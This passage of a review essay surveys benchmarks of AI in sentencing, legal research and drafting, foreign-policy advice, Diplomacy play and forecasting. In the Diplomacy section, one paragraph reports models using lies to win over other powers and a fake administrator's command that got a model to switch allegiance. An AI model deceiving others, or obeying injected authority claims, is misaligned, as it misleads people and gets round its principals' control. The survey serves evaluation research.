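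Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for every case. One sets out what the court decided. A "rigid" judgment applies the matching statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and an "ungrounded" one argues from the story of the case on legal grounds that the record doesn't support. The test then places a model's judgment with whichever of the three has the nearest outcome. The distance between two judgments *J* and *J*′ is

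ρ(*J*, *J*′) = λ_d · 1[*d* ≠ *d*′] + λ_s · |log(1 + *s*) − log(1 + *s*′)| / log(1 + *s*_max)

where *d* is the disposition, *s* is the length of the sentence, *s*_max is the longest sentence in the data, and the two λs are weights. The first term adds a fixed penalty if the dispositions differ. The second compares sentences by ratio instead of by subtraction. Suppose all three reference judgments impose prison: 18 months from the court, 48 in the rigid version and 6 in the ungrounded one. A model that proposes 30 months is only 12 months from the court and 18 from the rigid judgment, but the test places it with the rigid judgment, because 49/31 is a slightly smaller ratio than 31/19.

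| Model | Charge correct | Exact sentence correct | Nearest to court | Nearest to rigid | Nearest to ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 89.1% | 85.2% | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.8% | 74.2% | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 79.7% | 75.8% | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.1% | 68.0% | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 59.4% | 36.7% | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 47.7% | 28.9% | 70 | 19 | 39 |
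| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 32.8% | 18.0% | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The last three columns count cases out of 128, and "open" marks open-weight models, which anyone can download. GPT-5.6 was nearest to the court's judgment in 94% of cases (95% interval about 88% to 97%), and Gemma 4 31B was in 34% (about 27% to 43%).

Every model got the charge right more often than the exact sentence, as we would expect if codified rules make AI more reliable. But there are many more possible sentences than charges, so some gap would appear even if discretion made no difference. The gap is also only four points for GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, compared with 15 to 23 for the open-weight models, so whatever makes sentencing harder seems to affect stronger models much less.

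Tu and colleagues conclude that the kind of error changes with scale. When commercial models miss, they tend to be rigid and return the statute's default outcome, while open-weight models tend to argue from unsupported grounds. The evidence for the open-weight models is firmer because they missed more often. Seven of GPT-5.6's eight misses were rigid, but with so few misses, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 53% to 98%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had seven rigid misses out of twelve, which could easily be chance.

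The stronger, commercial models made both mistakes less often than the open-weight models. Each returned the statutory default in 7 to 15 cases, compared with 15 to 26. They nearly eliminated ungrounded judgments, making them in 1 to 5 cases each, compared with 28 to 58.

These placements are indirect evidence about how a model reasoned. The test compares only outcomes, so a well-argued judgment counts as ungrounded if the sentence it imposes is closest to the ungrounded one. The share of judgments placed with the court also closely tracks charge accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.98 across 14 systems), which suggests that the share mostly measures general competence.

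An exact match on 85% of sentences is surprisingly high for a discretionary decision, since two judges with the same file would probably often choose different terms. One possible reason is that the model's training data included reports of the outcomes, since all the cases had ended and their recordings were public. An alias doesn't disguise a crime with memorable facts, and Tu and colleagues report no test for such contamination. The comparable precedents in each file may also have helped the model by showing roughly what courts impose. That help would be legitimate, but a user with a new case would have to find the precedents first.

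Models that can't process audio evidence received a written description of it. When Tu and colleagues made the same substitution in their own system, its average score fell by 24 points, so missing audio may explain part of the gap between models.

That system, JusticeAgent, assigns one agent to each element of the offence and lets it assert only what the evidence supports. A judge agent then applies the law to the findings, using notes on how courts have treated comparable circumstances. Built on Qwen3.8-27B, JusticeAgent came closest to the court's decision in 85% of cases, up from 55%, and its ungrounded judgments fell from 30% to 5%. When the researchers removed the element-by-element structure, ungrounded judgments rose to 13% while rigid ones stayed at about 9%. Working through a written list of elements therefore seems to keep a weak model from inventing grounds. The notes on comparable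 cases were supposed to prevent rigidity, but removing them raised the number of rigid judgments only from 12 to 14, too small a change to show that the notes worked.

### Examination questions and clients' questions

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Chinese law with 176 examination-style questions, which supply the relevant facts and have an expected answer, and 473 consultations, in which a client tells a story and wants to know what to do. Most of the consultations were based on real users' queries. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each question, with checks worth between −10 and 10 points, so a misleading statement could lower the score. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum available.

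Fourteen of the 18 models scored higher on the examination questions than on consultations. Kimi K2.6, which had the best overall score, earned 81.6% on examinations and 72.8% on consultations. Two strong models did better on consultations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.1% on them and 66.7% on examinations, and GPT-5.2 scored 57.2% and 54.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute the usually lower consultation scores partly to the longer accounts that clients give, but in their data the examination questions were about a quarter longer on average. A better explanation, which they also give, is that a consultation requires the model to work out what the client wants, organise the facts and give advice that the client can act on.

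The difference between examinations and consultations largely disappeared on the 117 questions where every model scored below 75%. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, the best model on those questions, earned 50.0% on examinations and 51.5% on consultations. Some examination questions are therefore as hard for models as the hardest client questions. This doesn't refute the general pattern, because selecting questions by their low scores brings the two groups' scores closer together.

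Marking adds uncertainty, since the model judge agreed with human experts on 79% of checks (kappa 0.59). In one published example, a car's owner has mortgaged it, pledged it to someone else and failed to pay a repairer. The model being tested correctly ranked the repairer's claim first, then the mortgage, then the pledge. It earned points for the ranking but none on the checks that required citations to particular articles of the Civil Code. That answer would probably satisfy a client but might not satisfy a supervising lawyer.

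An older benchmark seems to contradict the idea that rules make legal work easier for AI. In *LexGenius*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 8,385 multiple-choice questions on Chinese law. All 12 did better on legal ethics than on applying the law. DeepSeek-R1, the best on average, scored 70.8% on ethics and 45.9% on application. The six legal professionals who took the test did slightly worse on ethics (85.2%) than on application (89.1%).

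The question format explains at least some of this. Liu and colleagues used a language model to write the questions on ethics and other "soft" skills, and every question had to have one correct option. Answering a dilemma in this format requires little discretion, and a model may easily recognise the kind of answer another model would write. LexGenius therefore does not show that ethical judgment was easy for the models of its time, although it does show that they had difficulty applying legal rules.

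### Completing a whole assignment

Most paid legal work involves more than answering one question. Harvey, a company that sells AI systems to law firms, built a benchmark from the assignments that a partner gives a junior lawyer. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. For each task, the agent receives instructions of about fifty words and a folder of relevant and irrelevant documents, and must produce a document that a partner could review.

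In one task, a fictional buyer is paying $458 million for a software company. The agent has to find the contract clauses that a change of owner would trigger, assess the risk and draft a memo for the board. The task's rubric has 57 criteria covering nine planted issues. Some criteria are factual, such as whether the memo mentions that a licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others concern how severe a risk is and what the buyer should do about it, which depend much more on judgment.

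The main metric is again the all-pass score. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

Scores on this measure rose quickly during 2026. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model in May completed 7.1% of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports a best score of 14.2% in July, and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports 27.1% on 19 November. A newer version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The best score on that version is 20.8%.

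| Test | Best system | All-pass score | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Not given |
| Artificial Analysis, July | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Vals AI, November | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

The testers used different software, judges and scoring rules, so the rows don't form an exact trend. Vals AI, for example, averages the all-pass scores from two model judges, and Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the 120 private tasks before its latest run.

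The typical failed legal assignment is a nearly complete document with a couple of gaps. If the private tasks have about 60 criteria each, like the public ones, Gemini 4 Argon missed about two per task. Its results match what 35 independent checks would produce, compared with three to five in the tax and bookkeeping tests. Tax errors spread to later totals, whereas an agent that overlooks a clause in one contract can still analyse the others correctly. A legal document with a couple of gaps is more useful than a return with the wrong tax due, provided that someone can find the gaps.

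A document can meet the criteria and still contain false statements, because the rubric may not cover them. In Artificial Analysis' newer version, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria, the highest share among the 15 leading entries, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. Astra for Law 6.2, which can search an index of legal sources, met slightly fewer criteria but averaged 0.03 material hallucinations.

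The benchmark doesn't sort its tasks by how much discretion they involve, and practice area is a poor substitute. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.0% to 98.5% of criteria in each of the ten areas Vals AI lists, from trusts and estates to energy. Success in one codified field also doesn't reliably carry over to others. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's tax benchmark, but its successor, Fable 5.2, fully completed only 5.0% of these legal tasks.

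### Legal research tools

Legal research should suit AI better than drafting or sentencing, because the authorities are written down and a database can hold all of them. Publishers built tools on this basis that search for relevant cases and statutes and then pass them to a language model to write an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

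For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims between March and May 2024. The group, based largely at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance so that it could not pick ones the tools had failed. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

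People often misread these figures, which count answers that misdescribed real cases as well as answers with fabricated citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), for instance, gives 17% to 33% as the share of responses with fabricated citations, but the true share must be lower. A tool could also have a low rate of these errors and still be unhelpful. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer to more than 60% of questions and an accurate one to only 19%, while Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65%.

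Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about recent changes or differences between jurisdictions, but they were also common on general questions, including some from bar examination practice books. Having a settled answer in the database therefore did not reliably prevent them. The tools did best on questions that contained a false premise.

Critics first objected to the study's choice of product and later to the study's age. The original version covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. In LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, said that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company then provided it, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools tested. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims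 from legal tech vendors* calls the study "old and outdated" and argues that citing it against vendors in 2026 is foolish because both specialised and general tools have improved so much. The article also reports that LexisNexis changed "hallucination-free" citations to "trustworthy" citations in the title of a blog post, and that its later marketing promised only to reduce errors.

The criticism is fair, but no published test appears to have repeated the 2024 questions on the current versions of the same products. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* summarises a July 2025 Vals AI test in which specialised legal tools scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%. This shows that legal research tools in general had become competitive with lawyers, but the test covered three smaller vendors and left out Westlaw and Lexis,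 so it doesn't give their current error rates. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* cites an April 2026 appeals court decision that found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel. Errors therefore still happen, though the decision doesn't indicate how often.

Even finding written rules can be difficult when the search is broad. In the Vals AI test, accuracy fell by 14 points when tools had to survey the law of all 50 US states. Both major publishers now sell AI surveys of this kind. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that LexisNexis promises to do in minutes what used to take weeks but gives few technical details.

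### Kinds of legal error

Invented legal authority is the best-known error and the easiest to detect, because a lawyer can look up the source and find that it doesn't exist. In 2024, the Westlaw tool answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines by describing a nonexistent paragraph of the federal rules. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions such hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

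Models invent cases more often than statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 66.9% of the precedents mentioned in models' answers were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the statutory provisions, counting quotations that contradicted the original. Supplying the text of the law lowered the rates for every model. This supports using codification to predict reliability, though models' familiarity with a law may matter as much as whether it is codified. The Japanese study's worst results were for the Code of Criminal Procedure, which models also cited least. A 2025 study of 2024 models, summarised by LLRX, found hallucination rates of 45% for legal questions set in Los Angeles and 61% for the same questions set in Sydney. For one local Australian tenancy statute, the rate reached 100%. Sydney's tenancy law is just as codified,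 but the models' training data probably contained much less about it.

Errors are harder to notice when the cited authority is real but doesn't support the claim. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and the tool linked to a real case by a different judge. More seriously, the Westlaw tool attributed a rule on repaying fraudulent loans to the Supreme Court when the court had held the opposite. Elsewhere it presented a defendant's policy as the court's view. Lexis+ AI relied on a California decision about searching cars and supported it by citing the case that had overruled it. Because each citation leads to a real document, a reviewer has to read it to find the mistake.

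*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of a case, and proposes testing for this. Most of those conditions have definite answers, even when finding them takes work. Better searching would fix only some of the failures. Magesh and colleagues traced 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations at least partly to poor retrieval, but 61% of Westlaw's involved errors of reasoning, often about documents that the tool had correctly found.

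A system can also have the right rule but weigh something wrongly. Sometimes the law itself fixes the correct weight. The researchers received an answer from Lexis+ AI stating that a federal appeals court had not settled which test of causation applies when employees claim retaliation under the Family and Medical Leave Act. The answer listed decisions on both sides, but the most recent decision was binding, and the contrary ones were older rulings from lower courts. A lawyer who knows how courts rank can correct that mistake with confidence.

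In sentencing, the law often leaves open how much weight each circumstance should get. A rigid judgment in JusticeAxis may name the correct offence, cite the correct statute and impose a sentence that the statute allows, but still ignore the circumstances that led the court to choose a different sentence. Formal verification would catch a missing element of the offence but would pass such a sentence. To find the error, a reviewer has to exercise the discretion that the system did not, by comparing the sentence with those in similar cases and deciding which differences matter.

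## Assessing policy analysis and diplomacy without agreed answers

Testers can at least compare a prison sentence proposed by an AI system with the one the court imposed. Policy analysis and diplomacy rarely have even that benchmark, because the government's decision may have been a mistake and nobody can observe what would have followed from a different one. Researchers therefore have to define accuracy in these domains before they can measure it, and most existing tests measure something other than accuracy.

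### Why accuracy is hard to define

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, group the obstacles under representation, inference and specification. Representation is difficult because the options are unbounded. A chess program can list its legal moves, but a foreign minister can propose any mixture of concessions, threats and legal instruments, and can negotiate away the institution that enforces the rules. A multiple-choice test has to leave out nearly all of these options.

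Governments' preferences are difficult to infer because governments keep some private and misrepresent others. Suppose an AI system advises that a rival would accept a ceasefire in return for a prisoner exchange. To grade that advice, a tester would need to know what the rival would have accepted, which the rival has good reason to hide.

Specification means deciding what counts as success. A government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival from the same agreement, and its ministries may rank these goals differently. Pozniak and Sania call defining success partly a political act, so an answer key for a whole negotiation would reflect someone's political priorities. Narrower parts of the work, such as whether a memo cites its evidence accurately, are easier to mark, and Pozniak and Sania propose testing those parts separately.

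They also tried to measure how little testing exists. They screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, of work published between 2018 and April 2026, and examined 1,370 candidates more closely. Only 12 papers evaluated AI for statecraft. Seven of those used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as stand-ins, and five covered what the researchers call real-world statecraft. They apply that label loosely, since one of the five compares human experts with language models in simulated wargames.

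The literature is thin, but the count of 12 is imprecise. It doesn't appear to include a well-known foreign-policy benchmark that Pozniak and Sania discuss elsewhere in the same paper. They checked 500 of the excluded records and found no missed papers. If that sample was random, up to about 0.6% of the roughly 78,600 excluded records, or about 470 papers, could still be relevant. Governments and their suppliers may also have run classified tests.

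### Testing preferences and play

Without agreed answers, a benchmark can still record which options a model prefers. The benchmark that the screen seems to have missed does this. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the data company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios, with 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void because it considers the terms unequal, and it wants the natural resources in the disputed land. The model must advise it either to accept the existing border or to rush troops into the area and bargain from there. Substituting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

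Models differed widely in how often they chose force in CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. When the alternative was not to use force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it about 17% of the time and the small model Llama 3.1 8B about 45%. Jensen and colleagues stress that the scenarios have no correct answers, so neither figure is a score. A model that never recommended force would give bad advice to a country under attack. A ministry can use the results to see which way a model leans and compare that with its own policy.

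They also describe older models. The first run covered seven models from 2024. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) added only DeepSeek V3, also from 2024. In CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* (2025), the team said it was evaluating recently released models to keep its results up to date, but it seems to have published nothing on models from 2025 or 2026.

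Games have a winner, which preference tests lack. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century. They negotiate freely and then reveal their orders at the same time, and no rule obliges them to keep a promise. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that turns the board into text so that ordinary language models can play. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model. The score for a game was

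score = *Y* + *C* + *W* × (1925 − *Y*_win)

where *Y* is the year the model went out of the game, or 1925 if it survived, and *C* is the number of supply centres (territories that support armies and fleets) it held at that point. *W* is 1 if the model won and 0 if it did not, and *Y*_win is the year of the win. A model that survives to 1925 with ten centres scores 1,935, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 1,953.

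Larger models generally scored higher, and the scores correlated moderately (0.65) with a popular chatbot ranking. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal moves. Diplomacy's movement rules are fully codified, so the models made these errors in the most rule-bound part of the game.

A high score is weak evidence of diplomatic skill. Cicero, a system Meta built in 2022, played at human level, but an analysis cited by Duffy and colleagues credits its success mainly to strategy rather than communication. In Duffy and colleagues' own games, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players could not exchange messages. When they could negotiate, its lead was 0.65 points, a difference well within chance. The researchers suggest that good relations may have made players reluctant to take territory from their allies. Many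 diplomats would count that as an achievement, but under the scoring formula it lowers a player's score.

The game can also reward behaviour that no foreign ministry could rely on. In a separate experiment, models playing Turkey tried to win over six powers that all regarded it as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey changed allegiances about as often as the best of these methods, and shifted them more than twice as far. Every recipient was the same small model, Mistral-Small, so an experienced ambassador would presumably be harder to fool.

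### Testing the reading of documents and the quality of advice

Policy analysts also spend much of their time reading reports, a task that allows something closer to an answer key. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, published by the research organisation RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems how faithful claims were to the reports they came from. The study used six categories of truthfulness instead of two, to capture problems such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. The systems chose the right category for 48% to 54% of the claims. Guessing among six equally common categories would be right about 17% of the time.

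That is a poor result for a task that involves no political judgment, but it doesn't establish how well current systems perform. The researchers call the results preliminary and the systems baseline configurations, and they recommend trying newer reasoning models. Overall accuracy also counts every misclassification equally, although accepting a false claim is worse than calling a partly inaccurate claim unsupported. A system with a perfect score could identify what a report supports but might still be unable to judge whether the report is right or what a government should do about it.

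PolicyBench is much larger and allows a comparison between rule-like and interpretive questions within policy work. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark, which has about 21,000 questions on US and Chinese policy, and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The best, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 66.3%. Many models scored above 75% on numerical problems and practical scenarios, which typically set out concrete conditions and follow rule-based logic. They did worse on questions about the ideas and institutions behind a policy.

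This fits the prediction that codification helps, but the scores for different skills do not. Averaged over all the models and both countries, they were about 53% for recalling facts, 61% for understanding policies and 72% for applying them. Recall was the weakest skill even though a question about a policy document's date, for example, has a settled answer. A settled answer apparently helps a model less than having the necessary material in front of it. The same was true of twelve university students without policy training, who did far better on recall questions when they could consult the policy texts. Access made little difference on questions of understanding.

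The three levels are not strictly comparable, because only the application level includes open-ended questions, for which model judges give partial credit. Most questions are multiple choice or true-or-false, so a model can do well by recognising the stated purpose of a rural funding scheme without being able to tell whether the scheme worked.

Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, tested models on giving advice. Their dataset, PubRec-Bench, contains 493 recommendations from 110 official or charity reports on care homes, foster care and child protection in the UK and US. A model receives the findings that led to a recommendation and has to write its own. Subject experts rated a sample of 240 recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On a scale of 1 to 3, they gave them about 2.8 for relevance to the findings and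 2.5 for agreement with the original report's recommendations. They judged about 60% actionable.

It is hard to say whether 60% is low, because the paper gives no matching figure for the recommendations that people wrote. Those human recommendations are also an imperfect answer key. One child-protection review found that staff should have explored the wider family, perhaps with a genogram (a diagram of family relationships). The recommendation for this finding was a seven-minute briefing on gut feelings and professional curiosity. A model that proposed training staff to draw genograms would have matched the official answer poorly, though some managers might have preferred its advice.

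No automatic measure correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings, and two of the three model judges gave higher scores to their own recommendations. The experts did not agree closely with each other either. Nobody carried out any of the recommendations, so even one that everyone found relevant and actionable might still fail in practice.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Adler and colleagues (August 2026), scores proposals for regulating AI by how much they emphasise different policy objectives. It deliberately does not assess effectiveness, so a high score would mean only that a proposal gives an objective a lot of attention, and the proposal could still fail to achieve it. Users can see which attributes the instrument covers and how it weights them, so they can decide whether its priorities match their own. The researchers also compare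 general-purpose language models with a model they calibrated to the rubric. Close agreement would show that a general model can apply the rubric as intended.

### Forecasts, where the answer arrives later

Forecasting is the part of policy work that most resembles a tax calculation, except that the answer comes late. If an analyst estimates in June the chance that a ceasefire will last until December, anyone can mark the estimate in January. A common measure is the Brier score,

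*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.81, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36. A good forecaster can be unlucky once, so the score means little until someone averages it over many questions.

The best AI systems now roughly match skilled people on ordinary forecasting questions. The latest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where automated forecasters, or bots, answer the same questions as professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question.

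| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to +6. Either team could be several points better, but a gap like those of early 2025 is very unlikely. The result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

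ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute had also acknowledged that the old baseline was a weakness.

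The Metaculus results largely answer this objection, because the professionals there made new forecasts each season. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that people still led by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but not in 2026. De Neufville argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he points to a public leaderboard where AI agents held five of the top ten places in August.

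A more serious objection for policy work is that some AI systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Many ForecastBench questions include the current market price, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) analysed the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August and found that 442 had done worse than the market price and that none, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. A ministry's own question usually has no market price, so a system that depends on one would lose its best source.

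Policy advice also needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government does something. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that officials mostly want this kind of forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new test is under way.

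Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because governments don't choose their policies at random. Suppose that half of all crises are severe, and that sanctions cut the risk of war from 40% to 30% in severe crises and from 5% to 3% in mild ones. Governments impose them in 80% of severe crises but only 10% of mild ones. War then follows 27% of crises with sanctions and 11% of those without. These figures would be correct forecasts, but they would make sanctions look dangerous even though sanctions reduce the risk in both kinds of crisis. The official needs a causal forecast, which compares the same crisis with and without sanctions.

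No one can rerun a real crisis to check such a forecast. Alexander reports that the institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. This could show how much accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions, though the result would apply to real crises only if the drop is similar outside the game.

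Success on familiar topics may not carry over to fast-changing ones either. Earlier in 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year at only 5%, but AI went on to solve one of these famous mathematics problems.

### How policy answers go wrong

Some answers change with the wording of the request. When Duffy and colleagues replaced their basic Diplomacy instructions with aggressive ones, Devstral-Small won nine games in ten instead of three, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. This is partly because the model did what it was told, but it also means that a score can depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Jensen and colleagues cite a more troubling result from earlier wargames, in which prompts with similar meanings led to inconsistent recommendations. Someone using AI advice in a crisis could get a different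 plan by rephrasing the question, and would have no agreed answer to show which plan was better.

Recommendations can also depend on which country asks. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* (2025) reports that all eight models tested gave more escalatory advice to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to China and Russia. The difference may be justified, because countries differ in military strength and alliances, and good advice should reflect that. A tester could check by stating the same military strength in each scenario and changing only the country's name. If the advice still changed, the model would be treating equivalent cases differently.

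Overconfidence is easiest to detect in forecasts. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most did worse than a forecaster who always gave the usual frequency of such events. Newer forecasting systems are much better, but they have had thousands of resolved questions to learn from. No comparable set of answers exists for correcting advice on whether to sign a treaty. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warns that models' crisis recommendations can seem confident while carrying strategic biases. This is plausible, but the CSIS benchmark recorded which options models chose, not how confident they were.

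Value choices are harder to see because they can be built into a ranking that looks technical. Suppose an AI system compares two proposals for regulating a new technology. The first scores 8 out of 10 for encouraging innovation and 3 for preventing harm, and the second scores 4 and 7. With 70% of the weight on innovation, the first wins by 6.5 to 4.9. With 70% on preventing harm, the second wins by 6.1 to 4.5. Both calculations are correct, so if the system writes a memo recommending the first proposal without giving the weights, it has made the political decision for the reader. Carvão and colleagues' instrument is useful mainly because it displays the weights.

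Unsupported factual claims are the most ordinary error and the easiest to check, but tests of advice mostly don't check for them. Edwards and colleagues infer from the experts' high ratings that GPT-4o rarely hallucinated, but those ratings measured whether a recommendation was relevant to the findings, and a relevant recommendation can still misstate what an agency did. The RAND test checks for such errors directly, and the systems it covered misclassified about half the claims.

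### Poor results and missing results

Evidence that AI does badly at policy work covers only a few tasks, and much of it is out of date. AI systems misjudged claims about reports, did worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones, and gave inconsistent advice in wargames. Each result comes from a preliminary test or from models that now have stronger successors. Such findings can become outdated quickly. In forecasting, for example, the professionals' lead over AI fell from 20 points to about one in roughly a year.

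Evidence on the central tasks is missing. None of these tests measures whether AI advice led to a better policy or a more durable agreement. Pozniak and Sania note that evaluations also rarely cover trust, emotion or cultural sensitivity, which can matter as much to a negotiation as its terms. The most useful data would come from real negotiations, but governments are reluctant to release those records even as they begin to use AI in such work. Officials can't conclude from this lack of evidence that AI is bad at diplomacy, or that it is safe to use.

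Some of the gap would be easy to close. Jensen and colleagues suggest giving their 400 scenarios to scholars and foreign-policy professionals. Where the experts mostly agreed, testers would have a rough standard for judging models.

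## Comparing reliability across domains fairly

Tests of AI in tax, law and policy differ so much that their scores can't show where AI is most reliable. One difference is the number of checks per task, which changes how many tasks a system fully completes even when its accuracy on each check stays the same. By the *pⁿ* formula, a system that passes 90% of checks will fully complete 66% of tasks with four checks, but only 24% of tasks with 13.7, the average in the bookkeeping test APEX-Accounting.

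Scores can diverge this way even within one profession. In Artificial Analysis' July run of Harvey's legal benchmark, Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of criteria and completed 14.2% of assignments. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* lists GPT-6 Astra at 88.9% of criteria and 73.4% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about five times the share of tasks despite meeting a smaller share of criteria, largely because Harvey's assignments have about 60 criteria each and Mercor's have fewer than five.

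A fairer comparison applies one method to several professions. Two benchmarks do this: APEX-Agents covers three professions and GDPval covers 44 occupations.

### Bankers, consultants and lawyers

*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 80 tasks each from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals built 31 simulated projects, each with email, chat, a calendar and documents. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* reports an average of 167 files per project and about four checks per task. The agent receives a single request, can't search the web, and completes the task only if its answer meets every check. A detail it needs, such as which calculation method the firm prefers, may be in an old email.

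In September 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 68.6% of the tasks on a single attempt. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* later listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, plus or minus 4.3 points. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives newer scores for each profession. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives each profession's scores on the first version of the test.

| Profession | Best score, January 2026 (first version) | Best score, November 2026 (version 1.1) | Checks per task (version 1.1) | Experts' estimate of hours per task (first version) |
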